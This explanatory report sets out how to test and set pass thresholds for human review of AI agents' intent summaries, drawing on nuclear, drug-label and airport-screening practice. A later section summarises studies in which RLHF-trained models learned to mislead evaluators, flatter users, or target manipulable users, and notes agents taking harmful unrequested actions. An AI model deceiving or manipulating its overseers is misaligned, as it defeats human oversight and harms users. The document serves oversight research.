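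Detection rates can vary as much between reviewers as between errors. An average of 60 per cent could mean that every reviewer catches about 60 per cent of errors, or that 65 of 100 reviewers catch 90 per cent and the other 35 catch 4 per cent. In the second case, more than a third of reviewers have almost no protection against errors in the summary, and finding out what they are doing may help more than improving the display for everyone.

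*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports wide differences among 48 physicians and final-year medical students who classified heart sounds with an AI system's advice. In the last ten trials, where the advice was always wrong, participants gave the right answer 58 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If they had all been equally good, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 16 points over ten trials, so participants probably did differ in how well they could do the task.

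Chance matters even more when each person judges only a few items. In Zheng's experiment, people who answered no questions accepted 46 per cent of replies on average, with a standard deviation of 36 points. But each person saw only three replies, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 28 points. A chart of individual scores would greatly exaggerate how much these people differed.

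If each person sees only one seeded error, everyone scores either 0 or 100 per cent, so the test cannot identify a group that catches almost nothing. The tester can compare departments or levels of experience, but the weakest reviewers may not share a job title. To find them, the tester needs a follow-up session with perhaps ten seeded errors per person. People will be more alert in that session, so it will understate how many reviewers miss nearly everything in ordinary use. Anyone who still misses nearly everything in the follow-up session needs help.

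If the company also uses an automatic check, whoever runs the test should find out which errors both the people and the check miss. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the AI reviewer blocked, but only six (5 per cent) of the 116 that it allowed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

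## Setting the pass threshold

Whether a detection rate is good enough depends on what happens when reviewers miss an error. Catching 56 per cent of errors, as reviewers did in the earlier invented results, would be enough for an agent that seldom makes mistakes and whose mistakes anyone can undo, but far too little for one that can delete a production database. A company should therefore base its *pass threshold* on the harm it wants to prevent. This threshold is the detection rate its reviewers must reach before it counts their approval as a safeguard. The company should set it before running the test, because people who choose a threshold afterwards are tempted to put it just below the result.

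### From tolerable harm to a detection rate

Let *e* be the share of summaries that contain a consequential error and *d* the detection rate. If someone corrects every error the reviewers catch, the share of all tasks that go ahead with an error is

residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*)

If the company can tolerate a residual error rate of at most *t*, reviewers must catch at least

*d* ≥ 1 − *t*/*e*

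Suppose the office manager and her colleagues send their agents 5,000 requests a year and 2 per cent of the summaries are wrong, so 100 are faulty. The company decides it can tolerate ten wrong actions a year, so *t* is 10/5,000, or 0.2 per cent. Reviewers must then catch 1 − 0.2/2, or 90 per cent, of the errors. If they caught only 40 per cent, roughly what Zheng's participants managed, 1.2 per cent of tasks would go wrong, or 60 a year, which is six times the company's limit.

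| Share of summaries with an error | Required detection rate if *t* = 1% | If *t* = 0.2% | If *t* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| 2% | 50% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 0.5% | No review needed | 60% | 90% |

The formula does not determine *t*, so the people who would suffer from the errors should help choose it. They will find it easier to think in incidents than in percentages. The head of design, for example, will have an opinion about how often her team can lose its software, but probably not about a threshold of 0.2 per cent. Counting incidents also shows how much stricter the threshold must become as people delegate more. If staff sent 50,000 requests a year and the company still wanted no more than ten wrong actions, *t* would fall to 0.02 per cent and reviewers would have to catch 99 per cent of the errors.

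The company can estimate *e* by comparing a sample of past summaries with what people wanted. If it finds six errors in 300 summaries, its estimate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. If *e* were 4.3 per cent, reviewers would need to catch 95 per cent of errors instead of 90. A cautious company would require 95 per cent until it had checked more summaries.

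Correction may also fail. People sometimes notice an error and approve the summary anyway, and an agent can misunderstand a correction as easily as it misunderstood the request. If only 95 per cent of the errors that reviewers catch end up corrected, reviewers need to catch about 95 per cent of all errors for 90 per cent to be corrected.

Improving the agent lowers the threshold. If 1 per cent of summaries contained errors instead of 2 per cent, reviewers could catch 80 per cent of the errors and still leave a residual rate of 0.2 per cent. Halving the agent's errors may well be easier than halving the reviewers' misses. But the company can't assume *d* stays the same when *e* falls, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

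### When review costs more than it saves

The earlier rule for when checking saves time left out false alarms. Let *R* be the cost of reading a summary, *A* the cost of sending one back, *L* the cost of an error that gets through and *F* the false-alarm rate. Review pays for itself on average if

*e* × *d* × (*L* − *A*) > *R* + (1 − *e*) × *F* × *A*

The left side is what the company saves by catching errors, and the right side is what it spends on reading every summary and sending back correct ones.

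Suppose reading a summary takes a minute of someone's time, worth $0.50, sending one back costs $4, and a missed error costs $200. If 2 per cent of summaries contain errors and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, reading and false alarms together cost about $0.70 per summary. Review covers that cost once reviewers catch about 18 per cent of errors. If they catch 40 per cent, review saves the company roughly $4,400 a year on 5,000 requests.

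Yet at 40 per cent, 60 errors a year still get through. Review can therefore be well worth having without being a safeguard. A company in this position should keep the approval step but not give the agent any power that is safe only if the step works.

Sometimes no detection rate is high enough to justify review. If only 0.2 per cent of summaries contained an error, a reviewer who caught every one would save about $0.39 per summary and cost about $0.70. Review also has little value when *L* is close to *A*. For example, if the user can see at a glance that an AI research report missed the point, running it again may cost little more than correcting the plan would have.

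The costs also determine how suspicious a reviewer should be. In the earlier example, the manager caught 70 per cent of errors and sent back 10 per cent of correct summaries, while her colleague caught 90 per cent and sent back 30 per cent. With the costs above, the two save the company exactly the same amount. The colleague would save more if a missed error cost $1,000, and the manager would save more if it cost $50. More generally, sending a summary back costs *A*, while approving it costs, on average, *L* multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. A reviewer should send it back whenever she thinks that chance is higher than *A*/*L*, which here is 2 per cent.

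A company that sets a minimum detection rate therefore needs a maximum false-alarm rate too, or reviewers could pass by rejecting everything. According to the formula, reviewers who caught 90 per cent of errors could send back 77 per cent of correct summaries before review cost more than it saved. Staff would give up on the agent long before then, so the practical limit is how many needless rejections they will put up with.

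Because the formula uses the average cost, it treats one loss of $200,000 as equivalent to a thousand losses of $200, although the company might not survive the single large loss. Where one error could do that much harm, the company should set the threshold by the tolerable rate instead of the average cost.

### Severe errors and weak reviewers

An overall threshold of 90 per cent allows reviewers to miss any ten of the year's 100 errors. Suppose 50 of those errors are of severity 1, the mildest, 40 are of severity 2 and ten are of severity 3. Reviewers who caught every error of severity 1 and 2 but missed every error of severity 3 would score exactly 90 per cent and pass.

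The company can prevent this by deciding how many misses it can tolerate at each level.

| Severity | Errors a year | Tolerable misses | Required detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 a year | 60% |
| 2 | 40 | 4 a year | 90% |
| 3 | 10 | 1 every five years | 98% |

These thresholds allow about 24 misses a year, more than twice as many as before, but almost none would be serious. The reviewers in the earlier invented results caught 80 per cent of severity 1 errors, 40 per cent of severity 2 and 60 per cent of severity 3, so they would pass only at the lowest level.

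A requirement of 98 per cent may be more than people can meet. The only reviewers who did that well in the research described so far were Kortum's voters, who had a written list and instructions to look for differences. The sensible response is to rely on another safeguard for those errors. The company could stop the agent from deleting storage accounts at all, or keep deleted accounts for 30 days so that someone can undo a mistaken deletion in minutes.

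A good average can also include reviewers who catch almost nothing. On a factory line where several inspectors check each item, one might catch what another misses. But usually only the person who made a request reviews its summary, so if they click "approve" without reading, nobody else will catch the errors. The company therefore also needs to set a minimum share of reviewers who must reach the bar individually, such as 90 per cent.

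The company can check this in a follow-up session with ten planted errors per person, like the one described earlier. If the pass threshold is eight, someone who catches 90 per cent of errors on average would pass 93 per cent of the time, and someone who catches half would pass only 5 per cent of the time. People are more alert in such a session, so a failure is stronger evidence than a pass.

### How many detections prove a pass

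Catching 27 of 30 planted errors gives reviewers an observed rate of 90 per cent, but it does not show that their true rate is that high. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 97 per cent. Reviewers should pass only if their results are good enough that reviewers with a true rate below the threshold would rarely achieve them.

The simplest test allows no misses. If reviewers' true detection rate is *d* and the trials are independent, the chance that they catch all *n* errors is *d*^*n*. If *d* is 90 per cent, that chance is 5.2 per cent for 28 errors and 4.7 per cent for 29. It is smaller still if *d* is lower. So 29 detections in a row support a rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence, supporting a rate of at least 95 per cent takes 59 in a row, and supporting at least 98 per cent takes 149.

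Allowing a few misses requires more trials:

| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed to support 90% | To support 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. If they run 29 trials, see one miss and then add 17 more to try to pass under the next row, they have had two chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95 per cent.

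Small tests also fail most of the review steps that are good enough to pass. Reviewers who really catch 95 per cent of errors would get through 29 trials without a miss only 23 per cent of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of showing that they catch more than 90 per cent, they would need about 180 trials, with up to 11 misses allowed. A failed small test may therefore mean only that the company hasn't tested enough. If the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, the reviewers have failed, but if it includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive.

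These numbers assume independent trials, which means different reviewers and a varied set of errors. If each person sees several errors, the tester has to multiply the number of trials by the design effect. Each severity level also needs its own sample. With one planted error per person, the tester would need 149 participants, all of whom catch their error, to show 98 per cent detection of the worst errors. A company with 40 staff cannot show this on its own, since even if all 40 catch their error, the result supports a rate of only about 93 per cent. It could pool its results with other companies that use the same agent, or accept that it will never have that proof and limit what the agent can do.

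### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of errors will together catch 84 per cent only if the second is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first has missed. In that case, each misses 40 per cent, so both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

A second reviewer is usually more likely to miss an error that the first one missed, because some errors are harder to see than others. For example, the earlier 60 per cent catch rate for errors of severity 3 combined 45 per cent of widened scopes with 90 per cent of reversed conditions. Two such reviewers working separately would together catch about 70 per cent of the widened scopes and 99 per cent of the reversed conditions. Since there were twice as many widened scopes, their combined rate would be just under 80 per cent, rather than the 84 per cent expected if every error were equally easy to see.

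People who work together are likely to do worse still. Engineers who carry out human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people's mistakes will contribute to accidents, adjust for this when they calculate the risk at a nuclear plant. Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, teach a method called SPAR-H, which has five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. If *p* is the chance of a failure on its own, the chance of a second failure after a first is *p* with no dependence, (1 + 19*p*)/20 with low dependence, (1 + 6*p*)/7 with moderate dependence, (1 + *p*)/2 with high dependence, and 1 with complete dependence. Applied to two reviewers who each miss 40 per cent of errors, the formulas give these results:

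| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Errors caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 84% |
| Low | 43% | 83% |
| Moderate | 49% | 81% |
| High | 70% | 72% |
| Complete | 100% | 60% |

The SPAR-H worksheet assigns complete dependence when members of the same crew act close together in time and in the same place. Two colleagues at neighbouring desks who approve a summary one after the other would fit that description, so the method would treat the second approval as adding no protection. The worksheet assigns low dependence when a different crew acts at a different time. The method also assumes at least moderate dependence for a third failure in a row and at least high dependence for a fourth, so each additional checker adds less protection. The exact figures are for nuclear crews and may not fit office workers.

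*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009) uses a 1991 hospital accident to teach how two checks can fail together. A physicist preparing a patient's radiation treatment picked up a chart from the left of the console and entered its settings. He and a doctor then confirmed that the machine's printout matched the chart. But the chart belonged to another patient, and the correct one was on the right of the console. They discovered the mistake only because an observer asked how long the treatment would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half and the physicist said more than 400 seconds, so the doctor looked at the chart again. By then the patient's lips had received an unintended dose of radiation.

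A colleague who checks an intent summary only against the manager's message can make the same mistake, because the message may itself leave out the finance team. In the hospital, the doctor's own expectation of how long the treatment should take exposed the error. The best second reviewer for the licence agent would be someone who knows from another source what should happen, such as the head of finance looking at a list of the licences her team is about to lose.

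### Pass marks in other fields

Regulators and standards bodies have long set pass marks for how many people must understand a text or symbol before the public relies on it. Most of these marks concern understanding, so a company can't use them as pass marks for noticing errors, but it can adopt some of the rules for applying them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires manufacturers to test whether people understand the label of a nonprescription medicine. Participants apply the label to imaginary cases, such as whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. Under the FDA's non-binding guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the manufacturer sets a target in advance for each main message, according to how much harm a misunderstanding could do. There is no universal pass mark. A message passes only if the lower end of the 95 per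 cent confidence interval is above its target, and normally every main message has to pass. The study should also be large enough to assess people with low literacy separately.

The FDA's rule is close to what a test of intent summaries needs, and slightly stricter than the calculation above. It allows a 2.5 per cent chance of passing when the true rate equals the target, instead of 5 per cent, so a test with no misses would need 36 trials instead of 29 to show a rate of 90 per cent.

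The guidance also states that these studies "do not predict consumer behavior", and the FDA recommends a separate study of actual use to find out what people do with the drug. The FDA also treats *self-selection* separately, meaning a person's decision whether to take the drug, based on the label and their own medical history. Self-selection is the closest thing in drug labelling to approving an intent summary, because the reader has to compare a text with something that only they may know. When a label study includes self-selection, the FDA advises manufacturers to recruit people who should not take the drug, much as a tester plants errors that people should reject. It also warns that prompting people to think about their medical history beforehand can bias the result.

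The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) includes a numerical threshold in its example of one acceptable test method. Interviewers ask at least 20 people about a medicine's leaflet, usually using 12 to 15 questions. Ninety per cent of participants should be able to find each piece of information, and 90 per cent of those who find it should show that they understand it. Together these come to 81 per cent, so the guideline sets the pass mark at 16 of 20 people answering each question correctly. The leaflet has to meet this mark on every question, so a good result on dosage cannot make up for a poor one on side effects. The guideline also forbids easy questions included only to secure a pass.

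A score of 16 out of 20 is weak evidence about any one question. If only 60 per cent of all patients could answer it, a sample of 20 would reach 16 or more about 5 per cent of the time, so the result supports a true rate of at least about 60 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The method suits its main purpose of finding faults in a leaflet and fixing them between rounds, but it would be a poor way to certify a safeguard.

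Tests of safety symbols also limit dangerous misreadings. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* cites a draft standard from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) that recommends at least 85 per cent correct answers and at most 5 per cent *critical confusions*. These are misreadings that could lead someone into danger, such as taking "no entry" to mean "exit". A symbol that 90 per cent of people understand would fail if 6 per cent took it to mean the opposite. The equivalent for intent summaries is a separate limit on how often people approve summaries containing the worst errors. According to the protocol, however, symbols for some messages are very unlikely to reach 85 per cent.

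ISO 9186-1 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard test of how well people understand symbols (ISO, 2014). Much of it is about method, including how to find the most comprehensible of several versions of a symbol and how to combine results from different countries. Researchers usually quote an ISO pass mark of 67 per cent, which they attribute to an older standard, ISO 3864. How people answer matters as much as the pass mark, because a list of options can give away the answer. According to In Compliance Magazine, the 2022 revision of ANSI's symbol standard dropped multiple-choice testing as outdated.

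Swain and Guttmann (1980) drafted the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a reference for estimating how often plant staff make mistakes. The final 1983 edition also estimates how often a checker misses someone else's error. For routine checks, the estimate is 10 per cent with written materials and 20 per cent without. It is 5 per cent for a special, one-off check when something has alerted the checker, and 50 per cent for a second checker on a routine task.

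Analysts use these figures to calculate a plant's overall risk, not as pass marks. Each has an uncertainty factor of five, so the 10 per cent could be anything from 2 to 50 per cent. The figures are based largely on expert judgement about trained staff following procedures. A company shouldn't assume that its own reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors just because the handbook gives that figure for a checker at a nuclear plant.

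| Field | What people have to do | Pass mark or estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug labels (FDA) | Apply the label to imaginary cases | Set in advance for each main message; the lower confidence limit must exceed it | Understanding |
| EU medicine leaflets | Find information and explain it | 16 of 20 people on every question | Understanding |
| ANSI safety symbols | Say what the symbol means | 85% correct, at most 5% critical confusions | Understanding |
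| ISO safety symbols | Say what the symbol means | 67% correct is the figure usually quoted | Understanding |
| Nuclear plants | Notice someone else's error | No pass mark; estimates of 80–95% for a single routine or alerted checker | Detection |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. That class would probably include an agent that rejected job applications on a manager's behalf, but not one that cancelled software licences.

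Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

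None of this sets a detection rate or a way of measuring one. A company could meet the wording with a clear display, a training course and a stop button without ever finding out how many errors its reviewers miss. Article 15 of the Act requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but no article requires them to state the accuracy of the people overseeing it.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. A provider that counts human approval among its safeguards could reasonably make one of those thresholds a minimum detection rate, although the Act doesn't say so.

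Article 14 does give one number, for how many people must check certain identifications. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Verifying separately makes the two checks less dependent on each other, but they are still not independent if both people compare the same poor photographs.

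These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

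### Can a threshold answer Green's objection?

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made by a machine alone, and others require that officials be free to overrule it or that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on abilities that people have mostly failed to show in experiments. People follow bad advice, overrule good advice and do not reliably tell the two apart.

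If Green is right about that, the policies are both ineffective and harmful. A government agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and defend it by pointing to the official who signs off each decision. This gives the public a false sense of security, and the official takes the blame for failures instead of the agency that chose the algorithm and the company that sold it. Intent summaries carry the same risk. A company could let its agent cancel licences without further controls because "the user approves every plan", then point to the manager's approval when the designers complain.

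A measured threshold answers the part of Green's argument about evidence. He objects to safeguards that nobody has shown to work, and a test with planted errors can show whether this one does. He proposes something similar himself, that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, support any human oversight with empirical evidence, and submit both to public review before adoption. If a company reported that its reviewers caught 40 per cent of errors against a threshold of 90 per cent, it could no longer present their approval as protection.

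However, the company usually runs the test itself, so it can choose a high *t*, plant easy errors, or report results from a group that was told to look for errors. A pass obtained this way would make weak review look more legitimate than having no test would, because it comes with a number. Publishing the threshold, the planted errors and the false-alarm rate would let outsiders judge whether the pass is meaningful, though an independent tester would be better still.

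Before the test, the company should also write down which permissions the agent will lose if the reviewers miss the threshold. For example, the licence agent might still be allowed to draft a list of cancellations but not to carry them out. Without this commitment, the company will probably respond to a failed test with another training course and leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

A threshold does not resolve Green's concern about blame. Even if reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors, someone will have approved each of the remaining ten a year. The company chose to accept about ten missed errors when it set the threshold, so it should be held responsible instead of the manager who happened to approve one. A detection rate also cannot settle whether a task should go to an agent at all. Reviewers might catch nearly every error in the summaries of an agent that rejects job applicants,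 and the applicants could still have good reason to object to its use.

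## Checking that a pass in the study holds in daily use

If the company's reviewers catch enough planted errors to pass, the result describes particular people reading summaries from one version of the agent over a few days. It has *external validity* if it also holds for other people and at other times. It may not hold six months later if the office manager has started approving summaries by reflex or the agent is making different mistakes.

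### What changes after the study

| What changes | Likely effect on the detection rate | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review hundreds of summaries instead of ten | Falls | Compare new users with long-standing ones |
| Errors are rarer than in the test | Falls | Repeat the test with fewer errors per person |
| Other work competes for attention | Falls, unless the study gave participants a main job | Compare busy weeks with quiet ones |
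| Trust grows after months without a visible failure | Falls, and some people stop reviewing | Count the people who switch approval off |
| Different people start using the agent | Could rise or fall | Test a sample of the new users |
| A new model version writes the summaries | Could rise or fall | Compare its errors with the old version's |

Real consequences may push the rate up, but most of the other changes push it down. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union lets airport staff inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time because of concern about sustained work, but that little is known about how performance changes over time. In a study described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, busy screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster. Anthropic's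 coding testers also refused fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions.

A study can't show how many people will stop reviewing, because participants have no way to turn off the approval step. Users of real products often turn such steps off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. People may be less inclined to skip an intent summary, because it interrupts them only once per task. But if reviewers caught 90 per cent of errors in the summaries they read, and a quarter of summaries went unread, they would catch only 67.5 per cent of all errors (0.75 × 90).

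A change in who uses the agent can matter as much. Suppose people who manage software for a living catch 90 per cent of errors and everyone else catches 60 per cent. A study in which four participants in five were software managers would give a rate of 84 per cent. If the company later opened the agent to all staff and only 30 per cent of its users were software managers, the rate would fall to 69 per cent, even though each group still caught the same share of errors. The tester can recalculate the rate for the new mix of users without another study if the original one reported the two groups separately.

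### Errors shaped by approval

A new model version may make errors that people are less likely to notice if it was trained on their approvals of earlier summaries. Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Decisions to approve or reject intent summaries would be an easy source of ratings, but a reviewer who misses an error rates a faulty summary as good. Training on these ratings would discourage the errors people catch and leave the ones they miss, even if nobody intended this and the agent was not trying to deceive anyone.

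In an invented example, an agent makes 100 errors, of which 50 are changed numbers and 50 are dropped exceptions. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of the changed numbers and 30 per cent of the dropped exceptions, or 55 errors in all. After training on approvals, the agent still makes 100 errors, but 10 are changed numbers and 90 are dropped exceptions. The same reviewers, catching each type at the same rate, now catch 35. A tester who reused the old planted errors, with their even split, would still measure a catch rate of 55 per cent.

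In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

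Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved more of their mistakes. Among cases that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a reward model built for the story task, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with one built from general chat preferences. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. People put in at least as much effort as before, and took slightly longer over the programs written after training. Those programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students thought of.

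In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged how much this proves. They examined the code and found that the reward models scored answers without seeing the story. The software had also cut the stories so short that, in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model being trained couldn't have worked out the answer, so it had little to learn except how to sound right. When they fixed these problems in one of the two story experiments and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

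The critics did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators, and they still consider the risk plausible. They also found shortened text in the programming experiment, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team replied that training software commonly shortens text and that real evaluators often have no time to check a long source.

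The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But training on intent summaries could resemble the disputed design. A reward model trained on the manager's approvals would receive her message and the summary, but no information about the finance team she forgot to mention. On that point, it too could score the summary only on whether it sounded right.

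There is firmer evidence that training on users' reactions can go wrong in real products. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI believes the ratings were one of several changes that contributed to the problem.

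Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot partly to earn heart reactions. The version trained most heavily for hearts received 28 per cent more of them in a live test but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. When the researchers overdid this training, the model began ending messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Errors might also be more common in the summaries that people check least carefully. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users could be manipulated, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with the rest. If an agent did the same with intent summaries, most of its errors would reach the people who approve most readily, and a test that gave everyone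 the same errors would not detect this.

None of these researchers trained an agent on approvals of intent summaries, so the danger to reviewers is an inference from related cases. It is still a good reason to plant errors that the current version makes. Developers can also reward something better than approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers, their models' remaining mistakes misled people far less often. *RLHS* (2025) reports that training models on feedback given after a simulated outcome, rather than on immediate feedback, made them serve people better but satisfy them less at the time.

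### Planting errors during real work

Airports have long tested their staff on the job. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that US baggage scanners would soon show fictional guns and other threats at random, to make screeners more diligent and record how they responded. In this method, called *threat image projection*, software adds a recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener presses a button to report the weapon, the system immediately shows that it was fictional, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

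*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to add a fictional threat to 2.9 per cent of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them. The study compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items. Those whose hit rate on the fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding a real item.

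However, the fictional threats were easier to find than the real ones, so a screener who catches 90 per cent of them will probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. There is less evidence that the method makes people better at the job. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but the screeners may just have learned to recognise the images, and the study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without them.

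A company could adapt the method to intent summaries as follows:

1. In about one summary in 50, software makes one small change to what the agent wrote. The agent takes no action yet.
2. The reviewer approves the summary or sends it back with a comment.
3. The screen immediately explains that this was a test and shows the change.
4. The reviewer then reads the agent's original summary, and the agent acts only if she approves that.

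Missing a planted error does no harm, because the agent never acts on the altered text. The second review is still necessary because the original may contain its own mistake.

With 5,000 requests a year, the company would plant 100 errors. If staff caught 80, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 71 to 87 per cent, which is precise enough to reveal a large decline across the company. The company would learn little about individuals, however. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projections per screener to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with even modest reliability, and over 200 to reach the level recommended when results affect someone's job. A manager who reviewed five summaries every working day would see about 25 planted errors a year, so reaching 100 would take four years. An office should not judge anyone on so few trials, even though airports in the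 EU must retrain screeners who score below a set level.

Consent is easier to get here than in a study with an uninformed group, because staff can agree to occasional tests without knowing when they will happen. Consumers should have to opt in. Knowing about the tests will probably make people more careful, so the measured rate applies only while the testing continues.

The tests could also damage trust, since the company is deliberately showing its staff false statements. If 2 per cent of summaries contain real errors and another 2 per cent contain planted ones, half of the errors people see are tests. If the agent improves until only 0.2 per cent contain real errors, and the rate of planted errors stays the same, ten in every eleven errors are tests. Some people may then stop taking errors seriously. A company should never plant errors in a document with legal force, such as the signed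 mandates in AP2, because if someone missed the error, the document would be a false record of their consent.

People may also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite a survey in which screeners thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) notes that the method works only if people can't find the threats by spotting traces of the editing. In summaries, those traces might be a slight delay or a clumsy join where an exception was removed.

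Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who raise an alarm and see no test message may assume the bag is safe. Similarly, the manager might object to a summary, see that it wasn't a test, and decide she was mistaken. The screen should therefore display a notice that the agent may have made a real error, with a request that she resolve it.

Researchers do not appear to have tried this method on intent summaries, so a company would do well to begin with volunteers.

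### What approval logs can show

A product can record approvals automatically, so companies are likely to rely on them. The approval rate depends on the share of summaries with an error (*e*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false-alarm rate (*F*).

approval rate = 1 − [*e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *F*]

Many combinations of the three give the same answer. Here are two invented teams:

| | Team A | Team B |
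|---|---|---|
| Summaries reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Summaries with a consequential error | 20 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 18 (90%) | 22 (22%) |
| Correct summaries sent back | 22 | 18 |
| Summaries approved | 960 (96%) | 960 (96%) |
| Errors that got through | 2 | 78 |

Team A, with a good agent and careful reviewers, has the same approval rate as Team B, which has a poor agent and careless reviewers and lets through 39 times as many errors. A change in the rate is also ambiguous. If it rose to 98 per cent, the agent might have improved, the reviewers might have stopped reading, or the errors might have become harder to see. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and that figure is open to the same range of explanations.

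The licence summary takes about five seconds to read, so anyone who approves it in one second hasn't read it. But taking a minute doesn't show that someone read it carefully, because they may have been answering the phone. Edits show which parts of a summary people change, but an edit doesn't always mean they found an error, since people also edit when they have changed their minds.

The best sign of a missed error is a later reversal. If the manager approves a cancellation on Monday and restores the designers' licences on Thursday, the summary was probably wrong. The company should link each reversal to the summary that authorised the action. It will still undercount errors, because people won't notice some and can't reverse others.

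An audit of approved summaries fills some of that gap. The auditor draws a random sample, asks each person what they wanted, and then shows them the summary again. Among 200 approved summaries, the auditor would expect to find about 16 errors from Team B and at most one from Team A.

Anthropic measured outcomes by having a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Outcomes like these are more informative than an approval rate, but the sessions were not a random sample, and the people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

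### When to test again

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent has a new model version or new instructions for writing summaries | Compare 300 summaries with what people wanted; retest reviewers if the number or kind of errors has changed |
| The summary or approval screen looks different | Repeat the full test |
| The agent gains a new power, such as deleting storage accounts | Set a threshold for the new errors and test those |
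| A new group of people starts using the agent | Test a sample of them |
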